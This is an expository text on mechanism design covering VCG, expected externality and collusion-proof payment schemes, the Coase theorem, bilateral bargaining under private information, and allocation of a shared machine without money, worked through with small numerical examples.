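| People who value the project at 10 | Chance | Total value if it goes ahead | Efficient decision | VCG payments collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
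| 0 | 1/8 | −18 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | −2 | No | 8 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 14 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 30 | Yes | 0 |

In the second row, each opponent blocks a project that would be worth 4 to the other two, so each pays 4. On average, the efficient decision is worth 9, and the operator collects 3 of that.

No other Groves payments would balance the budget here. The budget can balance only if $W$ is a sum of pieces that each leave out someone's report. To test this, we take the eight combinations in which each of the three people reports 10 or −6, add up $W$ for those with an odd number of 10s, and subtract $W$ for the rest. A piece that leaves out Ann's report has the same value whether she reports 10 or −6, and it counts once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The same is true of pieces that leave out Ben's or Cara's report. If the budget could balance, the result would therefore be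 zero, but it is 30 − 3 × 14 = −12.

If values can lie anywhere between −6 and 10, Holmström's result leaves only Groves payments, so an efficient rule can't both make honesty a dominant strategy and balance the budget. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont established this impossibility for collective decisions in general, though there are exceptions, such as the lighting example. With only the two values −6 and 10, a majority vote without payments would also work, because it always picks the efficient decision and nobody gains by voting against their own interest. But a vote doesn't measure how much people care, so two supporters with values of 1 would outvote an opponent at −6.

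Other Groves payments can leave a deficit instead. If the operator sets every $h_i$ to zero, each person receives the others' total value. With two supporters, the opponent would get 20 and each supporter 4, so the operator would pay out 28 for a project worth 14.

The budget imbalance matters less in large groups, as in Clarke's lighting example. According to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, Green and Laffont showed that for a choice between two alternatives, the expected imbalance can become negligible as the number of people grows. Three people deciding on one project can't rely on this result.

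### Paying for the average effect

Kenneth Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published another solution in 1979. They kept the efficient decision and the balanced budget but gave up dominant strategies, so honesty only has to be best on average when the others are honest.

A VCG payment depends on what the others actually report. An expected externality payment replaces this with an average over what they might report. In the earlier notation, let

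$$G_i(r_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\Big[\sum_{j \ne i} u_j\big(x^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_j\big)\Big].$$

This is the value that the others can expect from the decision if person $i$ reports $r_i$ and they report honestly. Person $i$ receives $G_i$, and the other $n-1$ people finance it in equal shares, so the net amount that person $i$ receives is

$$t_i = G_i(r_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} G_k(r_k).$$

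The budget balances whatever people report, because each person $k$ receives $G_k$ and the other $n-1$ people each pay $G_k/(n-1)$ towards it.

To see why honesty is best on average, suppose the others are honest. Person $i$, whose true type is $\theta_i$, then expects

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\Big[u_i\big(x^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_i\big) + \sum_{j \ne i} u_j\big(x^*(r_i, \theta_{-i}), \theta_j\big)\Big] - \text{a constant}.$$

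The constant is person $i$'s expected share of what the others receive, which person $i$'s report can't change. The rest is the average total value of the decision. As in the proof for VCG payments, an honest report maximizes the total for every combination of the others' types, so it also maximizes the average.

In the project example, each person expects 3 before anyone reports. With chance 3/8 a person wants the project and gets it, and with chance 1/8 a person is outvoted and loses 6. Ben and Cara together therefore expect 6. If Ann reports −6, the project goes ahead only when both of them want it, which is worth 1/4 × 20 = 5 to them. If she reports 10, it also goes ahead when just one of them wants it, and they expect 1/4 × 20 + 1/2 × 4 = 7. Measured against 6, the expected externality of her report is −1 or +1. (Measuring against 6 changes none of the payments, because the same amount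 drops out for everybody.)

Suppose Ann and Ben each report −6 and Cara reports 10. The project doesn't go ahead. Ann and Ben each receive −1 − ½(−1 + 1) = −1, and Cara receives 1 − ½(−1 − 1) = 2, so Ann and Ben each pay Cara 1. The next table gives the other cases.

| People who report 10 | Project | Each person reporting −6 receives | Each person reporting 10 receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | |
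| 1 | No | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | Yes | | 0 |

Ann always receives 2 more if she reports 10 instead of −6. If her true value is −6, the lie also raises the chance of the project from 1/4 to 3/4, which lowers her expected value from the project by 3. Lying leaves her 1 worse off on average, so she tells the truth.

### What honesty now depends on

The operator has to know how values are distributed. Suppose it calculates payments using even chances, but a person values the project at 10 only one time in ten. Ann's report decides the outcome only when the other two disagree, which now happens with probability 0.18 instead of 0.5. A false 10 costs her 1.08 on average but still earns her 2, so she lies.

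The values also have to be independent. Each person may still have an even chance of either value when people usually agree, but if Ann dislikes the project, she then has reason to think that Ben and Cara do too. If she puts the chance that they disagree at 1/4, falsely reporting 10 costs her only 1.5. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called independence "very restrictive". They proved that balanced payments can support honest reporting under a weaker condition on what people believe about one another, at least when each person has finitely many possible types. They left open whether that condition is necessary.

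Finally, each person must expect the others to be honest. If Ann thinks Ben and Cara will always report 10, the project will go ahead whatever she reports, so she may as well report 10 and collect the extra 2. Ben and Cara can reason the same way, so everyone always reporting 10 is also an equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the project always goes ahead and the total averages 6 instead of 9.

Reasoning about what others will report doesn't always lead people to report honestly. In another of Csóka's examples, people rule out, step by step, every report that can't do better than some other report. The two people with private values then always claim the higher one, and the group makes its largest investment even when this loses 5 and doing nothing would lose 0. The example depends on ties between equally good decisions. Csóka proves that if the best decision is always unique, honest reporting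 survives this elimination.

### Two people who lie together

The proof of honesty also assumes that people act alone. Suppose Ann values the project at −6 and Ben at 10, and they agree to both report 10. Cara reports honestly. The table gives Ann and Ben's combined payoff, including any payments they make or receive.

| Cara's value | Ann and Ben are honest | Ann and Ben both report 10 |
|---|---|---|
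| −6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |

Ann and Ben's combined average payoff rises from 2 to 5. Ann loses 1 from the deal and Ben gains 4, so if Ben pays her 2.5, each ends up 1.5 better off. Cara loses 4 on average, which is 1 more than the pair gains, because a project that two of the three people dislike sometimes goes ahead.

Equal shares make Cara worse off. Ann receives 2 more for her false report, and Cara pays half of that, even when the report imposes a project Cara dislikes. Safronov (2018), in *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation*, considers such payments unfair because people finance compensation for effects that didn't benefit them.

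In Safronov's example, a city can build one park, either near two neighbours or near a third person who lives elsewhere. A park nearby is worth 8 or 20 to each of them, with equal chances. Suppose it is worth 8 to each neighbour. Under VCG payments, if both neighbours report 20, they get the park for certain instead of half the time and pay nothing, as Ben and Cara did with the two machines. Under expected externality payments, only one of them needs to report 20, and their combined payoff rises from −1 to 5.5 on average.

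### Settling each effect between the two people concerned

Safronov's remedy makes each pair of people settle up for the effects they have on each other. Csóka and several co-authors developed the same idea for decisions made over time and called it the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism. People report at the same time, but the operator processes the reports in a fixed order. Before processing each one, it works out what everyone can expect from the decision, given the reports already processed and the distribution of the rest. If the next report raises what Ben can expect by 2, Ben pays 2 to the person who made it, and if it lowers it by 2, that person pays Ben 2.

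For the same project, suppose Ann and Ben each report −6 and Cara reports 10, and we process them in that order. Everyone starts with an expected value of 3.

| Report processed | What changes | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: −6 | Ben and Cara each fall from 3 to 2.5 | Ann pays 0.5 to each |
| Ben: −6 | Ann rises from −1.5 to 0, Cara falls from 2.5 to 0 | Ann pays Ben 1.5, Ben pays Cara 2.5 |
| Cara: 10 | Nothing, because the project is already off | None |

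In total, Ann pays 2.5, Ben pays 0.5 and Cara receives 3. Ann and Ben pay different amounts because of the order, although they reported the same thing. The operator can avoid this by averaging the payments over all possible orders. Ann and Ben then pay 3 each and Cara receives 6. When two people want the project, the opponent receives 2 and the supporters pay 1 each. Under expected externality payments, the outvoted opponent would instead pay 2 on top of losing 6.

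The budget balances because every payment goes from one of the three to another. An honest person's expected payoff is also fixed in advance. Whenever somebody else's report changes what Ann can expect from the decision, she pays or receives the difference, so her expected payoff stays the same. When the operator processes her own honest report, what she and the others can expect may rise or fall, but these changes average zero over her two possible values. She therefore ends with an average of 3, the same as she began with, even if Ben and Cara work together against her. The table compares her payoff under the two schemes, averaged over her two values, with payments averaged over all orders.

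| Ben and Cara report | Expected externality payments | Guaranteed Utility Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Both 10 | 1 | **3** |
| One 10, one −6 | 5 | **3** |
| Both −6 | 1 | **3** |

Ann and Ben no longer gain by lying together. If Cara is honest, she gets 3 on average, and the three of them can't get more than 9 between them. So if Ann and Ben's lies reduce the total, the loss comes out of their own share. In the earlier case, with Ann at −6 and Ben at 10, the pair get 4 on average if they report honestly and 3 if they both report 10.

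The bad equilibrium also disappears. Everyone can secure 3 by being honest, so nobody gets less in any equilibrium, and all three can get at least 3 only if the decision is efficient. If Ben and Cara always reported 10, Ann would report −6 and collect 2, and the project would still go ahead.

The fixed order also reduces how much people have to trust one another. Cara, who reports last, does best by reporting honestly whatever Ann and Ben have reported, as under VCG payments. Ben has to trust only Cara, and Ann has to trust both Ben and Cara. With only two people, expected externality payments already guarantee each person's average payoff, so the new scheme matters for groups of three or more.

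Lin, Onyeze and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation*, apply the guarantee to a shared computer where nobody pays money. They point out that an honest person still gets the promised average when the operator's rule is inefficient, but a liar might get more.

A 2019 Nottingham School of Economics summary of Safronov's paper suggests that, instead of sending bills, a mayor could make the payments by moving investment between districts, or the head of a hospital network by moving research budgets between hospitals. This works only if a pound of investment is worth about the same in every district.

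### The price of the guarantee

Both balanced schemes depend on the operator's probabilities. Suppose the operator assumes a 0.5 chance of a 10, the true chance is different, and the others are honest. Under expected externality payments, Ann still does best to be honest if the true chance is between 0.21 and 0.79. Under the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, with payments averaged over all orders, the range is 0.39 to 0.92. Neither scheme is clearly more robust. The mechanism's guarantee of a fixed average amount also fails when the probabilities are wrong. At a true chance of 0.3, an honest person gets between 0.2 and 1.8 on average, depending on what the others report.

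An operator who wants protection against collusion probably can't avoid this. Safronov cites a result by Jacques Crémer that, in general, no scheme can make honesty a dominant strategy for groups as well as individuals. Deckelbaum and Micali (2016), in *Collusion, efficiency, and dominant strategies*, cite a similar theorem of Green and Laffont's for auctions of several units in which people report only their values. They add that a later scheme avoids this limit by letting people report other information as well, but only if the operator knows the highest value anyone could have and can impose large fines.

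Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, gives up part of the guarantee instead. People first report the distribution of their own value and later the value itself. Suppose three people want a single object. The first person's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 14, the second's anywhere from 5 to 11, and the third's is always 8. Each can secure the payoff they would expect if all three shared their distribution, which is 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67 respectively. These add up to 9.5, only slightly less than the best possible average total of 9.94. But each person must still know their own distribution. Csóka doesn't expect people to report it truthfully, and claims only that in equilibrium nobody expects less than they could secure by reporting honestly.

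Most of the comparisons that favour the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism come from its developers. Csóka's table lists five yes-or-no properties. The mechanism has four of them, VCG payments have two, and expected externality payments have only one, a balanced budget. The table leaves out what happens when the probabilities are slightly wrong and whether users could follow the calculation. It also counts an unlikely bad equilibrium against VCG payments as heavily as a budget that never balances. Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) had already balanced the budget for decisions made over time. The criticism that their scheme may leave only inefficient equilibria comes from *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, by Csóka, Liu and colleagues. The static results are better supported, because Safronov proved them in a separate paper and the project example is small enough to check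 by hand.

The guaranteed 3 is also an average that Ann can count on only before she knows her own value. Once she knows it is −6, she expects to lose 2.5 under either balanced scheme, even if everybody is honest. If she could avoid both the project and the payments by staying out, she would.

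## Bargaining in place of a charge

People agree to a private bargain only if they expect to gain, so nobody has to be forced into one. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase argued that such bargains could make Pigou's taxes unnecessary, and that the taxes could even do damage.

### Coase's argument

Coase's first premise is that it takes two parties to produce a harm. In a London case of 1879, a confectioner had run a noisy mortar for more than 60 years when a neighbouring doctor built a consulting room against his kitchen. The noise kept the doctor from hearing his patients' chests, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. But the noise had hurt nobody until the doctor built there, and protecting the doctor hurt the confectioner. Coase thought the economic question was which loss was larger.

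The next premise is that the two can settle this themselves once the law has said who holds the right. Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. The third steer in the herd destroys crops worth $3. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 for keeping it. If he isn't, the farmer will pay up to $3 to be rid of it, so the rancher gives up $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. Sometimes both gain if the farmer leaves a field unplanted. If the field earns only $2 after costs and the herd would do $3 of damage to it, a liable rancher can pay the farmer $2.50 not to plant it.

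If bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the arrangement with the largest total value, whoever holds the right at the start. George Stigler named this conclusion the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) separates two claims in it. The first is that bargains are efficient if people are rational and bargaining is free. The second is that the outcome is the same under either legal rule, which also requires that wealth not limit what people can pay. Suppose a poor family would accept no less than $1,000 to put up with a noise but could pay at most $200 to stop it. If the noise is worth $500 to whoever makes it, the family has quiet only if the law gives it the right to quiet.

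Coase argues against the tax with the example of a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. A filter would cost $90 a year, while the neighbours could avoid the damage for $40 a year by moving or taking precautions. A tax of $100 leads the factory to buy the filter, which wastes $50 a year. With free bargaining and no tax, the neighbours would spend the $40 themselves if the factory had the right to smoke. If the factory had no such right, it would pay them between $40 and $90 to move or take precautions.

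The tax fails here because it equals the damage the smoke does before anyone has adjusted, which is the mistake Baumol and Oates later warned about. Once the neighbours have adjusted, the smoke costs them only $40, and a tax of $40 would let the factory keep emitting it. Coase accepted that a tax on the true loss of value would work, but he couldn't imagine how anyone would collect the detailed knowledge of people's preferences it required.

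Even a correct charge can make the outcome worse if the parties keep bargaining. In the earlier smoke example, a charge of 6 cuts smoke to the efficient 6 units. One more unit is then worth nothing to the factory after the charge but still does the neighbours 6 of harm, so they would pay the factory to cut further. The parties would settle on 3 units, where the net total is 27 instead of 36.

### What bargaining costs

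Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic". People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. If this costs more than they would gain from the deal, the right stays with whoever the law gave it to.

Bargaining quickly gets harder as the number of people grows. Oates and Baumol (1975), in *The Instruments for Environmental Policy*, found the argument for it plausible only when both sides are small groups, which rules out most serious air and water pollution. Suppose a factory's smoke is worth 150 to it and does 0.1 of harm to each of 1,000 neighbours, or 100 in total. If the neighbours have the right to clean air, the factory needs all 1,000 to agree, and any of them could hold out to sign last and demand most of the gain of 50. If the smoke is worth only 60 and the factory has the right to pollute, the neighbours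 have to raise more than 60 to stop it, and each would rather let the other 999 pay.

Medema describes a related objection, that if victims pay firms to pollute less, polluting becomes more profitable and attracts more firms. This doesn't happen where newcomers must buy land from existing owners, because the payments then raise the price of the land.

Coase had conceded much of this. He thought government regulation might well do better where smoke affects a great many people. His broader point was that bargaining, single ownership (as with Knight's private road), regulation and doing nothing are all imperfect, so economists should compare what each achieves in practice. Medema reads the article mainly as an argument for such comparisons, and notes that the bargaining result takes up only 14 of its 44 pages. Coase (1991) called the theorem a "stepping stone" to the study of economies where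 bargaining is costly in his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*. On this reading, the difficulty of bargaining among many people is one of the costs to compare, but the reading doesn't establish a general rule for when a charge is better than a bargain.

Baumol also disliked the idea that harm is reciprocal. By that reasoning, he wrote in 1972, "the murder victim too, is then always an accessory to the crime". Medema replies that the Coase theorem doesn't imply that victims should pay, since under the theorem the outcome is equally efficient whether or not they do. That reply is weaker when bargaining is costly, because the choice of legal rule then affects the outcome as well as who pays.

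### Bargaining when values are private

Paul Samuelson complained in 1963 that two people who can deal only with each other may never agree on how to split the gain. If each side's value is private, some failures to agree are unavoidable, however easy it is to talk.

Suppose a neighbour has the right to clean air, and a factory wants permission to emit smoke for a day. The smoke is worth $v$ to the factory and does harm of $c$ to the neighbour. Both values are independently and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. A deal is efficient whenever $v$ is larger than $c$, which happens half the time. In those cases $v - c$ averages 1/3, so efficient trade is worth 1/6 a day on average.

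Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a natural procedure for this. Both sides write down a price, and if the factory's offer is at least as high as the neighbour's demand, they make a deal halfway between the two. Honest prices would lead to every efficient deal, but each side gains by shading. In equilibrium the neighbour demands $\tfrac{2}{3}c + \tfrac{1}{4}$ and the factory offers $\tfrac{2}{3}v + \tfrac{1}{12}$. If the harm is 0.4 and the smoke is worth 0.6, the demand is 0.52 and the offer 0.48, so they miss a deal worth 0.2. If the smoke is worth 0.8, the offer is 0.62 and they settle at 0.57. In general, the offer reaches the demand only when

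$$v - c \ge \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy does better in this example. Their general theorem covers any buyer and seller whose values are independent and can fall anywhere within their ranges. If the ranges overlap, no procedure can always be efficient, run without a subsidy, make honest reporting each side's best choice on average, and leave each side willing to take part once it knows its own value. The expected externality payments of the previous section meet the first three conditions by making participation compulsory.

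The theorem doesn't apply if the ranges don't overlap. If the smoke is always worth more than 0.6 and the harm is always below 0.4, a price of 0.5 suits both sides every day. The theorem can also fail if only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, and at a fixed price of 2 they trade exactly when the buyer's value is higher.

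### Why a quarter

The loss arises because each side must gain enough from bargaining to be honest about its value. A factory whose smoke is worth slightly more than $t$ can pretend that it is worth exactly $t$. It would then get deals as often as a factory at $t$, on the same terms, and keep the small difference each time. It will therefore be honest only if it expects to do better than the factory at $t$ by at least that difference times the chance of a deal, which is $t$ under efficient trade. These steps add up from 0, so a factory with value $v$ must expect at least $v^2/2$, which averages 1/6. By the same argument, the neighbour must expect at least $(1-c)^2/2$, which also averages 1/6. Together they need 1/3 on average, but the deals are worth only 1/6, so somebody else would have to supply the other 1/6.

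VCG payments need a subsidy of exactly this size. The factory pays the harm $c$, and the neighbour receives $v$, which is what the permission is worth to the factory. Each deal therefore costs the operator $v - c$, the whole gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in general the smallest subsidy that makes efficient trade possible is

$$\int \Pr(c < t)\,\Pr(v > t)\,dt,$$

which here is the integral of $t(1-t)$ from 0 to 1, or 1/6.

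Without a subsidy, the parties have to give up some deals. Letting a factory with value $v$ make a deal raises the reward for honesty that every factory with a higher value must get, and these are a share $1 - v$ of factories. Letting a neighbour with harm $c$ make a deal likewise raises the reward for every neighbour with less harm, a share $c$ of neighbours. Each deal therefore adds $1 - v + c$ to the rewards and produces a gain of $v - c$. The gains cover the rewards only if $v - c$ averages at least 1/2 over all the deals the parties make.

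The efficient deals have an average gap of only 1/3. Dropping the deals with the smallest gaps raises this average with the least loss of gains. If the parties make only deals with a gap above $g$, the average is $g + (1-g)/3$, which reaches 1/2 when $g$ is 1/4. They then miss 7 out of 16 efficient deals, but because these have the smallest gaps, the average gain (counting no deal as zero) falls by only about 16 per cent, from 1/6 to 9/64.

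The Coase theorem remains true if private information counts as a cost of bargaining, but it is then less useful as a guide to policy. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, observed that some economists thought the theorem had large implications for government while others saw it as a tautology. The impossibility result depends on the quasilinear assumption that a pound matters equally to everyone. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if their wealth affects their choices enough. They consider realistic degrees of risk aversion sufficient in some cases.

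### Charge or bargain

The table compares ways of deciding about the day's smoke. The average gain is measured against a day without smoke and excludes transfers of money.

| Arrangement | The factory smokes when | Average gain | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge equal to the day's harm | $v > c$ | 0.167 | Knowledge of $c$ |
| VCG payments | $v > c$ | 0.167 | A subsidy averaging 0.167 |
| Best voluntary bargain | $v - c > 1/4$ | 0.141 | Consent of both |
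| Charge fixed at 1/2 | $v > 1/2$ | 0.125 | Knowledge of the average harm |
| Price of 1/2 that either side may refuse | $v > 1/2 > c$ | 0.125 | Consent of both, and a sensible price |
| Broker who maximises profit | $v - c > 1/2$ | 0.083 | Consent of both |

A charge doesn't require anybody's consent, so neither side can block it by holding out for better terms, but the regulator has to estimate the harm. In this example, a charge that misses the true harm by $e$ loses $e^2/2$ on average. A regulator who knows only the average harm does worse than the best bargain. A regulator who can tell whether the harm is above or below 1/2 can charge 0.75 or 0.25, and the average gain is 0.156, more than any voluntary bargain can achieve. The charge and the best bargain do equally well when the regulator's typical error is about 0.23.

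The bargain needs no estimate from an outsider, but the equilibrium assumes that each side knows how the other's value is distributed. With a fixed price that either side may refuse, neither needs to know this, because each only has to compare the price with its own value. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that some fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Here the two medians are equal, and a price of 1/2 loses a quarter of the possible gains.

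### Who holds the right

If the factory instead has the right to smoke, the neighbour must pay it to stop. By the same calculation, under the best bargain it stops only when the harm exceeds the value of the smoke by more than 1/4. The harm and the value are within 1/4 of each other on 7 days out of 16. On those days whoever holds the right keeps it, so whether there is smoke depends on who has the legal right, even though bargaining is free.

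*Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (2002) extends this result to quantities that can vary, such as the amount of smoke. For a broad class of preferences, even the most efficient bargain favours the starting point, so whoever holds the right has a strategic advantage. McKelvey and Page (2000) tested this with pairs of bargainers in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Private Information in the Coase Theorem*. Outcomes were significantly less efficient and more biased under private information than under full information, and many bargains broke down.

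It would therefore help to give the right to whoever is likely to value it more, as Coase recommended in his Nobel lecture. But this requires a rough estimate of the harm and the benefit, the same kind of knowledge needed to set a charge.

Another option is to divide the right. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that equal ownership makes efficient, voluntary and self-financing deals possible if both sides' values come from the same distribution. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the factory may smoke, unless both sides agree to an auction beforehand. Each side writes down a bid, and the higher bidder decides about the smoke and pays the other side half the winning bid. In equilibrium, both bid two-thirds of what the decision is worth to them, so the side that cares more always wins and the average gain is the full 1/6. Whatever its value, each side expects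 to gain at least 1/24 over the coin toss. A neighbour who owns the whole right exaggerates the harm because she is always the seller, but if she owns half, she might end up buying and pay more for an exaggerated bid.

### How many must agree

Private information can become either less or more of a problem as the number of parties grows. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites results in which trade becomes nearly efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, because no single trader then has much influence on the price. These results apply when people can trade units separately, as with pollution permits, but not when one factory's smoke reaches everyone and all the neighbours have to consent.

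Suppose the smoke is worth 6 to the factory and there are ten neighbours, each with a private harm between 0 and 1. The smoke is worth more than the total harm on about 86 per cent of days, but if the factory offers each neighbour 0.6, all ten accept on only 0.6 per cent of days. A better procedure could raise that figure, but as the number of neighbours grows, each one's answer has less effect on whether the deal goes ahead, so exaggerating the harm becomes safer.

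A regulator who knows only that the harm averages 0.5 per neighbour would charge 5. The factory would then smoke every day, which would achieve about 94 per cent of the possible gain. With more neighbours, the differences between them tend to cancel out, so the regulator's estimate of the total harm becomes proportionally more accurate.

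## Repeated use, and charges paid in credits

A group that shares a machine all year makes hundreds of decisions instead of one. Each person's values change from day to day, and only that person learns the new ones. Repeated use adds two difficulties. Today's use can affect what other people get tomorrow, because a job that doesn't run today joins tomorrow's queue. People can also learn about one another from earlier decisions and payments, and may use that knowledge when they next report their values.

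### The loss today and the loss later

Suppose the machine runs one job a day, and each day of delay halves what a job is worth. On the original day the jobs were worth 18 to Ann, 14 to Ben, 10 to Cara and 6 to Dan, so the best plan is to run them in that order. Without Ann, the other three jobs would be worth 14 + 5 + 1.5 = 20.5. With her, each runs a day later and together they are worth 10.25, so Ann's job reduces the value of the others' jobs by 10.25. An auction for that day alone would have charged her 14, which is too much because Ben can still run his job the next day.

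Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, turned this calculation into a general rule. In every period, user $i$ pays

$$p_i = \sum_{j \ne i}\big[v_j(a_{-i}) - v_j(a)\big] + \delta\big[W_{-i}(a_{-i}) - W_{-i}(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ is today's decision, $a_{-i}$ is the decision that would have been best without person $i$, and $v_j$ is what a decision is worth to person $j$ today. $W_{-i}$ is the most that the others can expect from tomorrow on after that decision, and $\delta$ is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps if it comes a day later.

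The first term is the others' loss today, which is 14 in Ann's case. The second is their later loss, which is negative here because the others still have Ben's job to run tomorrow. It equals ½(13 − 20.5) = −3.75, so Ann pays 10.25. Ben then pays 3.25 tomorrow, Cara pays 0.75 the day after, and Dan pays nothing. If a day's delay reduced a job's value by only a tenth, Ann would pay 2.79.

Everyone in this example knows their value at the start, so one round of ordinary VCG payments would have been enough. One round is not enough if people learn their values along the way. Suppose the machine serves one person a day for two days, and waiting does not reduce the value of a turn. A day is worth 10 to Ben. Ann has never used the machine. A day is worth either 4 or 14 to her, with equal chances, and she can find out which only by trying it.

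Ann should have the machine on the first day, even though her average value for it is 9 and Ben's is 10. On the second day it can then go to whoever values it more, which yields 14 or 10 with equal chance. The total averages 21, against 20 if Ben has both days. Ann pays 10 for the first day, and another 10 for the second if she keeps the machine. She loses 1 on average on the first day and has an even chance of gaining 4 on the second, so she gains 1 on average overall, which equals what her presence adds to the total.

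Under these payments, honesty is best for each person whatever the others know that day, as long as the others keep reporting honestly. Because of that condition, honesty is not a dominant strategy. Reports are public, so Ben could announce that he will bid 20 tomorrow if Ann takes the machine today. If she believed him, reporting honestly would mean paying 10 for something worth 9 and gaining nothing from it later, so she would do better to report that she has no chance of a high value. To carry out the threat, Ben might have to pay 14 for a day worth 10 to him.

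Nobody ever gains by leaving the scheme, and the operator never has to put money in. Bergemann and Välimäki also proved that, when preferences are varied enough, no other efficient scheme keeps people honest in this sense, keeps them willing to stay, and stops charging anyone who no longer affects others. The proof assumes that one person's information is unrelated to another's. As with static VCG payments, the money leaves the group.

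### Charging only for the surprise

Athey and Segal's balanced team mechanism (2013) keeps the money inside the group by extending expected externality payments to multiple periods. They illustrated the difficulty with an example of a two-period trade, in which the seller learns its cost before the first delivery and the buyer learns the value of the second delivery only between the two deliveries.

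Suppose $x$ units cost the seller $s x^2/2$, where $s$ is equally likely to be 2 or 3. A unit is worth 12 to the buyer in the first period and either 12 or 18 in the second. The efficient delivery is the buyer's value per unit divided by $s$, so the efficient first delivery is 6 units if $s$ is 2 and 4 units if $s$ is 3.

In the second period, a report of 18 instead of 12 raises the seller's cost by 45 if $s$ is 2 and by 30 if $s$ is 3. Ordinary expected externality payments would charge the buyer the average, 37.5. But a buyer who has just received 4 units knows that $s$ is 3. If the buyer's value is 18, reporting it would bring 2 more units, worth 36. That is less than the charge, so the buyer reports 12.

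Charging the buyer for the seller's actual cost fixes this but gives the seller a reason to lie. A seller with $s = 3$ could claim that $s = 2$ and raise its average reimbursement from 39 to 58.5. The extra 19.5 is more than the 15.75 it would otherwise lose by lying.

Athey and Segal's solution charges the buyer only the difference between the cost its report causes and the cost expected given the seller's report. If the seller has reported 3, the buyer pays 15 after reporting 18 and receives 15 after reporting 12. If the seller has reported 2, the buyer pays or receives 22.5 instead. The buyer still faces the true extra cost of a high report, but the seller expects to receive nothing on average, whatever cost it has reported, so it has no reason to exaggerate.

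Csóka points out that in this example the payments are the same as those of the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism. With three or more people they generally differ, and the balanced team mechanism is then open to the same collusion as ordinary expected externality payments. Bergemann and Välimäki add that Athey and Segal could ensure continued participation only under conditions on how people's values change and how much they care about the future. Athey and Segal's scheme covers people who take hidden actions, such as putting in effort, unlike the dynamic pivot mechanism.

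### Why money was useful

A university department can't easily bill its laboratories for time on a shared computer, and a charity can't charge for food. Suppose Ann and Ben share a machine that runs one job a day. Each day, each has either an urgent job worth 10 or a routine one worth 2, with equal chances. If an urgent job always goes first, their combined value averages 8 a day. If the operator asks who has an urgent job and charges nothing, both will claim one every day. The machine then goes to one of them at random, and the average falls to 6.

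Asking users for a rating from 1 to 10 doesn't help, because everyone can answer 10. Lin and colleagues add that two honest people may mean different things by a 7. Without money there is no common unit for adding up users' values, so designers usually compare what each user gets with a fair share, as that user values them.

Without money payments, something else has to discourage users from exaggerating their values, and some waste may still be unavoidable. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a problem with two objects, the best honest rule without payments uses lotteries that leave possible gains unused.

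### Withholding part of a share

In 2013, Richard Cole and co-authors proposed that users pay with part of the resource itself. Their partial allocation scheme starts from the proportionally fair division, which maximises the product of the users' values. A two-user example in *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) shows why that division needs protection against users misreporting their values.

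Suppose a machine's day hours are worth 4 each to Ann and Ben, and its night hours are worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Ben. A rule that maximizes the product of their values gives Ann all the night hours and a quarter of the day hours, so each of them gets a value of 3. If Ann claims that the night hours are worth only 1 to her, the rule gives her three-eighths of the day hours instead, and her true value rises to 3.5, a gain of 17 per cent.

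Partial allocation multiplies each person's share by the fraction

$$f_i = \frac{\prod_{j \ne i} v_j(x)}{\prod_{j \ne i} v_j(x_{-i})},$$

where $x$ is the proportionally fair division and $x_{-i}$ is the one that the others would have without person $i$. The operator withholds the rest, and nobody uses it. Ben would have the whole machine without Ann, which is worth 5 to him.

| | Ann is honest | Ann claims that nights are worth 1 |
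|---|---|---|
| Ann's value before withholding | 3 | 3.5 |
| Ben's value before withholding | 3 | 2.5 |
| Fraction Ann keeps | 3/5 | 1/2 |
| Ann's final value | **1.8** | 1.75 |

Ann's final value is her own value multiplied by Ben's, divided by a number she can't affect. The rule maximises that product for the reported values, so she can't gain by lying. When values are measured in logarithms, the reduction in Ann's value is the VCG payment, collected in machine hours.

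Partial allocation wastes a lot here, because Ben keeps only half of his share, which leaves him with 1.5. If the operator had ignored the reports and given each of them half of the day and half of the night, Ann would have had 3 and Ben 2.5. Partial allocation does better when tastes differ more. If Ann could use only the day hours and Ben only the night hours, neither would harm the other, and both would keep their full shares.

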